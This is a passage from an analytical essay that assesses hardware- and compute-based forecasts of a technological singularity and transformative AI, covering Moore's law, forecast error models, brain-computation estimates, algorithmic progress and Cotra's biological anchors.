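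If electricity use had grown in step with the data, the internet would have consumed the world's entire supply by 2019, or by about 2025 with the two-year doubling time that Lahoz-Beltra also mentions. Neither happened, so either the data grew more slowly or the equipment became more efficient. Energy may well limit the growth of information, but predicting when requires an estimate of how fast efficiency improves, which Lahoz-Beltra's model leaves out.

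Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, expects no crisis. He fitted curves to seven estimates of the digital data produced each year, which rise from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012. The last points were forecasts, since he was writing in 2011. An exponential curve fits the estimates with a correlation of 0.9997 and a logistic curve with 0.9999. He preferred the logistic curve, which levels off at 13.2 zettabytes (13,200 exabytes) a year. On this curve, production reaches half of that level in 2015 and 90% by 2020.

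Seven data points from the early part of the curve can't show whether growth is exponential or logistic. Makarenko's two curves differ by less than 1% in 2012, but by 2020 the exponential gives about 64 zettabytes a year and the logistic curve about 12. He rejects the exponential because by 2342 people would be producing more bits in a year than there are particles in the universe. That is impossible, but it only shows that growth must slow at some time in the next three centuries, and it gives no reason to expect the logistic curve's midpoint in 2015.

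Makarenko has a better argument for a ceiling. He assumes that people are the main producers and consumers of digital data, so data production should level off once the world's population does. But his own figures show that a person can produce far more data than before, and he admits that computers might eventually generate much of the traffic among themselves. Human population size seems an especially poor guide to how much data machines will produce if they become intelligent enough to cause a singularity.

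### Genomes and complexity

When biologists began to measure DNA, they found that the amount in a cell does not reliably reflect the complexity of the organism. Some single-celled organisms have several orders of magnitude more DNA than a human cell, a puzzle known as the C-value paradox. Much of this DNA is repetitive or has functions other than storing genetic instructions.

Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, count only functional DNA and leave out repeats. When they plot this count against the time each major group of organisms appeared, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of 376 million years. They extend the line back to a genome of one base pair, which puts the origin of life at 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, they conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived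 as bacterial spores.

Others would take this as evidence that the growth rate was not constant. Some biologists think the earliest life evolved much faster because it had no competition, but Sharov and Gordon, who cite them, argue that early evolution was probably slower because the first organisms lacked efficient ways to copy themselves. Their chart cannot show which view is right, because all its points come from after the disputed period. Forecasters who extend a trend into the future also lack data from the period they are estimating.

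Even Sharov and Gordon's improved measure fails for intelligence, showing no difference between a mouse and a human, because the differences lie in human minds and culture. They accept this and look for other measures of human progress. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years in the first part of the twentieth century, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They infer that the complexity of civilization doubles roughly every 20 years, far more slowly than computer speed.

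On this basis they call any prediction of a singularity flawed if it rests on a single technology. They argue that investors put money into whichever industry is holding back growth, so that industry improves very quickly until something else becomes the bottleneck. This is a good reason not to treat the growth of computing as the growth of everything. They applied the argument less successfully to computing itself, which they thought had already become a cheap commodity and would be less revolutionary from then on. Shortly afterwards, AI developers began to need enormous amounts of it. A count of patents measures the number of documents, which is not obviously closer to complexity than a count of bytes.

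### What a byte leaves out

Totals in bytes have the same weakness as raw DNA. If a million people each store the same film, the film counts a million times. Television accounted for well over 90% of the information that people communicated through technology. Hilbert and López count an empty disk as full because they had no reliable figures on how much of the installed capacity people used. Their adjustment for compression removes repetition within a file, but it gives random noise the highest count per byte of original data. A long record of coin flips keeps its full size because it has no pattern that a program could use to shorten it, while a book of the same length shrinks considerably.

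Hilbert himself told Muehlhauser that bits measure "how much", "not 'how good'". He argues that researchers have to measure quantity first, because otherwise they will confuse the effects of more information with those of better information. They can then compare the effect of each bit in different uses. This approach is sensible for social science, but a forecaster has to know the effect in advance to work out a date.

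The strongest defence of these totals is that no program can use more memory or computing power than exists, whatever the bytes contain. Data also matters because modern AI systems learn from examples, and some of the growth has been in useful material such as text, which rose from 0.3% of the information flowing through telecommunication channels in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007.

A limit of this kind gives an earliest possible date, and for storage that date passed long ago. Gillings and colleagues cite an estimate that a human brain can store about 10¹² bytes. The world's devices could already hold 2.6 million times as much in 1986. Storage would matter more if the singularity required billions of machine minds instead of one, but computing would then be the tighter constraint. By the same estimate, the world had enough storage for 290 million brains in 2007. Its general-purpose computers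 could match the nerve impulses of only 64 brains, or 6,400 using the lowest estimate of a brain's nerve impulses that Gillings and colleagues cite.

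## Whether the trends can be relied on

For a distant threshold, the calculated date depends mainly on the doubling time, so it matters whether forecasters have measured it correctly and whether it will stay the same. The records of chips and computer prices are long enough to check the measurement fairly well. It is harder to check whether the doubling time will stay the same, but researchers have tested how well similar trends predicted the costs of dozens of technologies in the past.

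### How well the records fit Moore's law

Some critics think Moore's law never held. Tuomi's 2002 paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how people kept restating it. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chips that were cheapest to make per component. In 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips, and by 1979 he was describing the trend line as a limit, with most of Intel's chips below it by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Other writers then applied the law to the processing power of a chip, the power of a whole computer and finally the computer's price, usually with the 18-month doubling time that Moore disowned.

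Tuomi even disputes that Moore's first forecast came true. In 1975 Moore pointed to a memory chip with 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but then calculated as if it had 64,000, close to the 65,000 he had predicted. The complaint is fair, but if 32,000 is right, Moore was off by one doubling after ten years, which is an error of one year at his predicted pace.

Tuomi's stronger evidence comes from Intel's microprocessors. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The number then rose sharply again, largely because Intel moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor. Two versions of the Celeron released a couple of months apart in 1998 had 7.5 million and 19 million transistors, and the extra transistors were for memory.

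These large swings mostly cancel out over the whole period. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. An 18-month doubling time predicts about 1.5 billion, so Tuomi is right that the popular version of the law is badly wrong. A two-year doubling time predicts 52 million, which is very good for a 29-year forecast.

Kurzweil can accept most of this criticism, because his law of accelerating returns is about how much computing a dollar buys and covers several technologies besides chips. Tuomi's price data are a more serious challenge. By about 1990, economists had found that quality-adjusted computer prices were falling by 20–30% a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 and 23. That is still slower than a halving every 18 months, which requires a fall of 37% a year. Later declines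 were faster. Microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35% a year from 1985 to 1996 (12% in 1988, 66% in 1995), and desktop computer prices fell by 41% a year in the late 1990s, halving every 16 months.

The price of computing fell roughly exponentially, and the fall sped up towards the end of the twentieth century, as Kurzweil says it should. But nobody knows the pace very precisely. For the late 1990s, some ways of adjusting for quality show personal computer prices rising, while others show them falling by more than 30% a year. For $1,000 to buy a million times as much computing would take 38 years if the price of computing halved every 23 months, and 62 years if it halved every 37 months.

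### Growth in steps

A trend in chips carries over to computers only if everything else keeps up, including cooling, software and sales. Clock speeds stopped rising in the early 2000s because faster switching produced more heat than the chips could shed. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which only helps with work that programmers can divide among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make it more than ten times faster. Neural network training divides well, so AI has benefited more from the extra transistors than most software has. Sales also have to grow to pay for the more expensive factory that each generation of chips needs.

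Progress on the chips themselves may also be less smooth than it looks. Burg and Ausubel, in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied chips that Fairchild and Intel made between 1959 and 2013. When they counted transistors per chip, they got doubling times of 14 and then 25 months, much as Moore had. But chips had also become larger, so transistors per square millimetre is a better measure of miniaturization. That density doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973.

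Burg and Ausubel found that chip density grew in six waves, each with at least a tenfold rise over about six years followed by at least three years of little change. They compared this model with simpler ones using a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters; lower is better. An exponential whose growth rate changed once scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six S-curves scored −46. The six waves may be partly an artefact, since the algorithm was designed to look for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and the data covered only one company's best chip for each year. It seems safer to conclude that growth was uneven than that it came in exactly six waves.

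Uneven growth can mislead anyone who measures the trend over a short period. During a wave, density doubles about every 22 months. Including the pause, a tenfold increase takes nine years and the doubling time is about 33 months, the same as the long-run figure. A forecaster who measured only the wave would expect a millionfold increase in 36 years, while one who included the pause would expect it in 54.

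The waves fit Kurzweil's picture of one S-curve taking over from another, and Burg and Ausubel link several to particular inventions, such as a new kind of transistor or a new light source for printing circuits. They also found that miniaturization had slowed since 2000. They speculate that density might level off after one or two more waves, but they have no official figures after 2013 because Intel stopped publishing them.

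### Faster than exponential growth

The best statistical support for Kurzweil comes from much longer data series. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of performance: storage capacity, transmission speed and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They include only the machines that set a new record at each date.

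Nagy and colleagues rejected simple exponential growth for all six series because the doubling times had become shorter. This is evidence against critics who think Kurzweil mistook ordinary exponential growth for something faster.

Nagy and colleagues fitted three alternatives to the exponential: a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of exponentials with a sudden change in growth rate between them. The pair of exponentials scored best on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to establish which curve is right, so the results don't confirm Kurzweil's formula. The curves lie close together over the period with data but diverge widely after it.

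In the hyperbolic model, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, which would give a date for the singularity, when the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. If the doubling time is now two years and shrinks by 0.03 years annually, it will reach zero in 67 years. If it shrinks by only 0.02 years annually, it will take 100. Rates this small are hard to measure from a few dozen scattered records. Nagy and colleagues calculated the dates for all six series and judged them far too uncertain to use.

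Hardware sold since then allows a rough check on Kurzweil's formula, which predicts 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 at the start of 2025. In January 2025, Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999. After inflation, that is only slightly more than $1,000 in 2000. The result depends heavily on the numerical precision, meaning how many binary digits the card uses for each number:

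| Precision | Calculations per second | Shortfall against the formula | Year in which the formula reaches this level | Average doubling time since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 480 times | 2016 | 20 months |
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 30 times | 2020 | 15 months |

The doubling times start from the formula's own value for 2000. Four bits can represent only 16 values, but many neural networks run acceptably at this precision, and Kurzweil meant to count simple neural calculations. On that generous basis, his forecast was between four and five years too early by 2025, and at 32 bits it was about eight years too early. This is not a terrible result for a forecast from 2001, but his formula needs the doubling time to keep shrinking, so the forecast will be further off each year unless progress speeds up considerably.

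### How quickly a forecast goes wrong

Even a correct trend should come with a margin of error, and hardly any of the forecasts of a singularity include one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large it should be. They assumed that the cost of a technology follows a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

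where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. A bad year is never made up later, because the next year's change starts from the new, higher cost. In the older way of fitting a trend, each year's departure from the line is temporary, so errors hardly grow with time if the slope is right.

In the random-walk model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

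where K is the typical size of a shock and m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used. The term τ comes from future shocks, which pile up even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, televisions and beer. For each possible date in the past, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then. The formula described the forecast errors well once they allowed for shocks that tend to carry over into the following year.

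The transistor data cover 38 years. The logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, so the cost halved about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. The table applies the simple formula to these numbers, with ranges wide enough to include the true value 95% of the time. It also shows the results for a forecaster who has only five yearly changes to work from.

| Years ahead | Cost may differ from the forecast by a factor of | Error in the date | Error in the date with five yearly changes |
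|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | ±3 years | ±7 years |
| 20 | 15 | ±5 years | ±13 years |
| 50 | 200 | ±11 years | ±31 years |

Allowing for the shocks that carry over would widen the ranges for the long record by about a sixth. Even so, the errors are surprisingly small. At the rate transistor costs fall, a cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of 200 moves the date by only about a decade. People who extrapolate hardware trends can reasonably claim their method has a better record than intuition. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

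The ranges still leave out some important risks. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, and their model assumes that the average rate of progress never changes. They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This makes sense for studying improvement, but someone looking at a new technology doesn't know whether its costs will fall.

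It is also unclear what makes costs fall. Moore's law relates them to time. Under Wright's law, an older rule from manufacturing, cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made doubles. As Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* explains, the two rules are equivalent if production grows exponentially, which it has for a wide range of products. This makes them hard to tell apart using past data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules' forecasts and found that their errors were usually similar in direction and size.

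Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose a factory has been making chips at a constant rate for ten years. Its total output doubles after another ten years, then after another 20, then after another 40. Under Wright's law, each further cut in cost of the same percentage would take twice as long as the one before, while under Moore's law costs would keep falling at the same rate. A forecaster who extends Moore's law for 50 years is therefore probably also assuming 50 more years of rapidly growing production.

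### Ceilings

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, and Modis believes every exponential trend will turn out to be an S-curve with a ceiling. He argues that the ceiling for computing is too low for a singularity. By his calculation, an S-curve that has reached 13% of its ceiling is about 15% below the exponential it resembled, a noticeable gap. So if a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling should be at least seven times the present level.

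That gives only a minimum. To get a maximum, Modis assumes that a process below about 10% of its final size can't yet have a serious impact on society. He compares it to a seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. Computing clearly had a serious impact by 2012, when he was writing, so he concludes that it could grow by a factor of 14 at most. The whole argument depends on this analogy, but a technology could easily change society a great deal and then grow another thousandfold.

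For chips, he relied on Moore's expectation that three more generations remained. Three doublings would multiply the transistor count by eight, though he thought the real increase might be smaller because the slowdown would be gradual. The newest processor on his chart, Intel's Poulson of 2012, has 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. In 2021 Apple released a laptop processor, the M1 Max, with 57 billion, a doubling about every two years since Poulson. Burg and Ausubel also mention an AI processor with 1.2 trillion transistors, but it is the size of a whole silicon wafer, so it's not really a fair comparison with an ordinary chip.

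Modis also predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. Even if that included everyone in the US and the EU, more than 60% of people elsewhere must have been online. Modis did say that use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor, on a new S-curve that would start after a lull of about a decade. But if a new S-curve can always raise the ceiling, we can't use the ceiling to rule out a singularity.

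His method has worked in other cases. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States by the mid-1990s, when many people feared far worse. Later figures matched his prediction. By 1988 the epidemic may already have been far enough along its curve for the slowdown to show.

Earlier on, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows 5% a year reaches 2.70 after 20 years if its ceiling is 100 and 2.72 if its ceiling is 1,000, so a forecaster at that point could not tell the two ceilings apart.

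Modis fitted S-curves to world population data from two periods and got very different forecasts. The curve based on data from 1900 to 2009 flattened out during this century, while the one based on data since the time of Christ rose to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is over 400 billion, while the United Nations projection is around 11 billion. Modis does not take the higher forecast very seriously. He is surely right that the growth of computing will level off some day, but he has no reliable way to tell whether this will happen before or after machines reach a given threshold.

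### The cost of staying on the trend

A trend can also look steady because people put more and more effort into keeping it going. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His main example comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing the labour and capital it devoted to research.

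*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the safety of advanced AI, agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common. It also quotes the claim that nearly every part of medicine is now an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially. In drug development, at least, the trend has been the opposite. Thorstad cites a finding that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

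Thorstad calls the situation in semiconductors unsustainable. He must be right in the long run, but his figures don't suggest a sudden stop. An eighteen-fold rise in chip research over 43 years is about 7% a year. That is faster than the world economy grows, but chip research is a small part of the economy, so the rise could probably continue for decades. The cost of factories may be a tighter limit. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubles every three years. At that rate, a factory that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 trillion in 30 years, and very few products could earn enough to cover that.

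The computing used to train AI models depends much more directly on money. Since about 2010, the amount developers use for their largest models has grown roughly fourfold a year, or doubled every six months. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, better chips contribute only a factor of 1.4 a year, and developers have to get the other factor of 2.8 in other ways. They can train for longer or use their chips more efficiently, but they have mostly bought more chips.

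Spending can't grow like that for long. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on one training run and increases the sum 2.8-fold every year. The cost passes $100 billion in the seventh year and exceeds the output of the world economy in the fourteenth. Well before then, investors would want a return, and the developer might be unable to get enough chips or electricity at any price.

Once spending grows no faster than the world economy, at about 3% a year, the doubling time of training computation rises from six months to about 22 months, and a millionfold increase takes about 37 years instead of ten. Anyone who extends the recent growth of AI training to a distant threshold therefore needs to estimate when spending growth will slow. If the threshold is close, more spending can bring it forward. Going from $100 million to $100 billion immediately buys a thousandfold increase in computing,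 which would otherwise take 20 years of better chips. But a developer can make that jump only once, because the next thousandfold increase would cost $100 trillion.

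## Whether brain-equivalent hardware marks the event

Most hardware forecasts use the computing power of a human brain as their threshold. Even if the trend continues, the predicted date means little unless the estimate of that power is about right and something important happens when computers reach it.

### How much computing a brain does

AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates of the computing needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities. The estimates ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. If hardware performance doubled every two years, it would take 106 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

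The estimates differ partly because researchers were asking different questions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to emulate a human brain, which means simulating it in enough detail that the simulation behaves like the original. The answer depends on how much detail is enough. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for three levels of detail, with the earliest year in which they expected a million dollars to buy that much computing:

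| What the program simulates | Operations per second | Year, if ordinary computers set the trend | Year, if supercomputers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send each other pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The neuron's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not the method resembles the brain's. He consulted more than 30 experts and mainly used three ways of estimating the amount.

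One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its parts and what they do. If a brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each connection carries between 0.1 and 1 pulses a second on average, and modelling the effect of a pulse takes between 1 and 100 operations, then multiplying these gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of this range because he assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second.

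Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scale up the computing power they need to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, since the retina may not be typical of the brain and the programs may not do everything the retina does. Some newer models of the retina's neurons suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

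Physics also sets a maximum on how many operations the brain can perform each second. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that.

Carlsmith found the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that a computer would also need enough memory and have to move data quickly enough.

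His plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At two years per doubling, even a forecaster who knew the hardware trend perfectly would be unsure of the date by about 27 years.

### Thresholds that computers have already passed

The largest computers passed most of these figures some time ago. The table shows the first supercomputer to exceed each figure on the standard test for ranking such machines, treating the figures' different units as equivalent.

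| Estimate | Operations per second | First machine to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, lowest level | 10¹⁸ | Frontier, 2022 |

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time (Yudkowsky, 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). Supercomputers reached that speed eight years early, but there was still no human-level AI by 2010.

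Moravec later answered that the hardware must also be cheap, and set the price at $1,000. By that standard, his 1998 forecast of the 2020s was good. The Nvidia graphics card that fell short of Kurzweil's formula does reach Moravec's 10¹⁴, for about $1,000 in 1998 money. It can run language models that hold a conversation and write computer programs, which Moravec could fairly count in his favour. But developers first had to train those models on far more expensive hardware.

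His economic argument would also work at prices far above $1,000. Carlsmith noted that a processor performing about 10¹⁴ operations per second cost around $10,000 in 2020, so 10¹⁵ cost about $100,000. Over three years of continuous use, that is $3.80 an hour plus electricity, much less than most workers earn in rich countries. By Carlsmith's best guess, brain-equivalent hardware was therefore cheap enough to compete with people in 2020. Developers still had no program with human abilities to run on it.

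A more modest defence is that brain-equivalent hardware was only a necessary condition. Moravec and Kurzweil both gave separate reasons to expect the software to follow. Brain emulation clearly requires more than computing. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated progress in computing, scanning, neuroscience and funding together, and found that the technology most responsible for delays varied.

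If the hardware is only a necessary condition, the trend gives an earliest possible date but doesn't show how long the wait after it will be. Even the earliest date is doubtful, because most of Carlsmith's methods estimate how much computing is enough, and a better program might need less. Yudkowsky was confident that one could. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things in parallel. A chip that performs a billion steps one after another can imitate parallel work, but slow parallel parts can't always imitate fast sequential work. It would be surprising if evolution, using such slow components, had found the way of thinking that needs the least computing.

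### Training and better algorithms

AI systems need much more computing to learn a task than to perform it. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

The same would probably be true of a program with human abilities. Suppose it runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs about as much experience as a 30-year-old has had, roughly a billion seconds. Training it would then take 10²⁴ operations. A computer just fast enough to run the program would need 30 years to train it, and finishing in three months would take 120 times as much hardware. The program might also need more experience than a person does. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about five million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

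Better algorithms reduce these requirements, so the threshold comes down while the hardware improves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests to place the models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To measure k, they looked at three families of language models from Meta. Within each family the models differed in size but had the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability came from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to train a model of a given capability therefore fell by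 a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

This number is very uncertain. Each family contained only four models, and using one family's k instead of another's changes the answer from 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

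MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation between 2023 and 2025. The computation required fell by a factor of 16 per year for the typical level, and by a factor of 60 in a weighted average across levels. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200.

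Older studies found slower progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for computer vision, or a factor of 2.5. MIRI cites a factor of three a year for training language models between 2012 and 2023. The table shows how long algorithms alone would take, at each rate, to reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10,000.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Time to save a factor of 10,000 |
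|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2.5 times | 10 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 4 years |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | 2–3 years |

At a two-year doubling time, hardware takes 27 years to improve by the same factor. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, algorithms account for more than half of the recent growth in the capability of the best models, so a forecaster who plots only hardware may leave out most of the progress.

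The highest rates don't apply to a singularity, though, because they measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to repeat what somebody has already done. Later developers can copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs, and some may prepare their models for the tests. A singularity requires a capability that nobody has reached, so the first developer to reach it will have no one to copy.

### Cotra's biological anchors

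Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful version of the method in 2020. She tried to estimate when AI would become "transformative", meaning it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used Carlsmith's brain estimates as an input, but her threshold was the total computation needed to train such a system. She also allowed for better algorithms and larger budgets as well as cheaper hardware.

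Nobody knows how much computation that training would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

- the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up
- the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing as the brain
- the same for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes
- the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations, nearly all of them in tiny worms

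She considered separate cases in which the brain-sized network would have to learn from tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks require more computation because the network has to run for longer before it gets feedback on each attempt.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into a probability distribution for the computation required. For each future year, she then estimated how much computation a developer could afford:

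effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The chance of transformative AI by that year is the share of the distribution below this amount. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. This is much better than a single date like Kurzweil's 2045, because it shows how uncertain the method's estimate is. Even the 10% and 50% dates are 21 years apart.

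### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers. In his view the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building intelligent programs, and how much computing a program requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot, and not knowing one of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He also pointed out that 2050, roughly Cotra's median, was 30 years away when she wrote. This fits an old joke, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that human-level AI is always forecast to be 30 years away. The match is a reason to be suspicious of her forecast, but it doesn't identify an error in it.

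Cotra's model did account for progress in knowledge, by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that researchers find different methods, which use computing in different ways, rather than just making the same methods more efficient. At Cotra's rate, algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky found it absurd to conclude that someone with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing could have matched any achievement of 2021.

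He was probably right about that, but his test mainly shows that the rate was too low. If efficiency had tripled every year, the 2006 methods would get about 14 million times as much computing, and it is much less obvious that they would still fail.

His better argument was that an estimate based on present methods is more likely to be too high than too low. People rarely forget efficient methods, so the resources needed to build a given AI system fall over time. Such an estimate therefore shouldn't be treated as the middle of the range.

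Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, largely accepted this but drew a different conclusion. Karnofsky (2021) argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. If a crude way of building AI would work with a certain amount of computation, a better one should need no more, so AI is likely to arrive by the time that amount becomes affordable. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he also disputed Yudkowsky's impression that the report assumes transformative AI will come from today's machine-learning methods.

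This is a reasonable use of the anchors, and it holds up against most of Yudkowsky's objections. It still depends on the crude method working, which nobody has shown for a system with human abilities. A more generous anchor also makes the limit less informative about the date. Few people doubt that rerunning the whole of evolution would produce intelligence, but no one will be able to do it for a very long time. Most readers also took 2052 as the most likely year, which a limit can't provide.

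### Six years later

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox that checked a later version of her model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, although she did not account for developers also training their models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI put the improvement at 200%, a tripling each year.

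Alexander says the gap between the computation available in 2020 and the threshold was about 12 orders of magnitude. With constant growth rates, it is easy to work out how much each error mattered:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective computation | Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Cotra's, with actual algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13 years |
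| Cotra's, with actual growth in computing | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to slow eventually. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Her worry was sensible, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

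Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the forecast was too confident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. A range of rates would have given early dates a higher probability.

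The anchors, which had attracted most of the ridicule, had little effect on the estimate. Alexander says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. He considers the anchor based on tasks lasting a few seconds refuted, because AI systems can already do most of them.

Compute-based reasoning worked well from 2020 to 2026. When GPT-3 was the most advanced language model, Cotra expected AI to keep improving mainly because developers would spend much more on computing, and they did. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, as this approach assumes. Anyone who had dismissed the whole approach because Moravec's forecast failed in 2010 would have been badly unprepared for these years.

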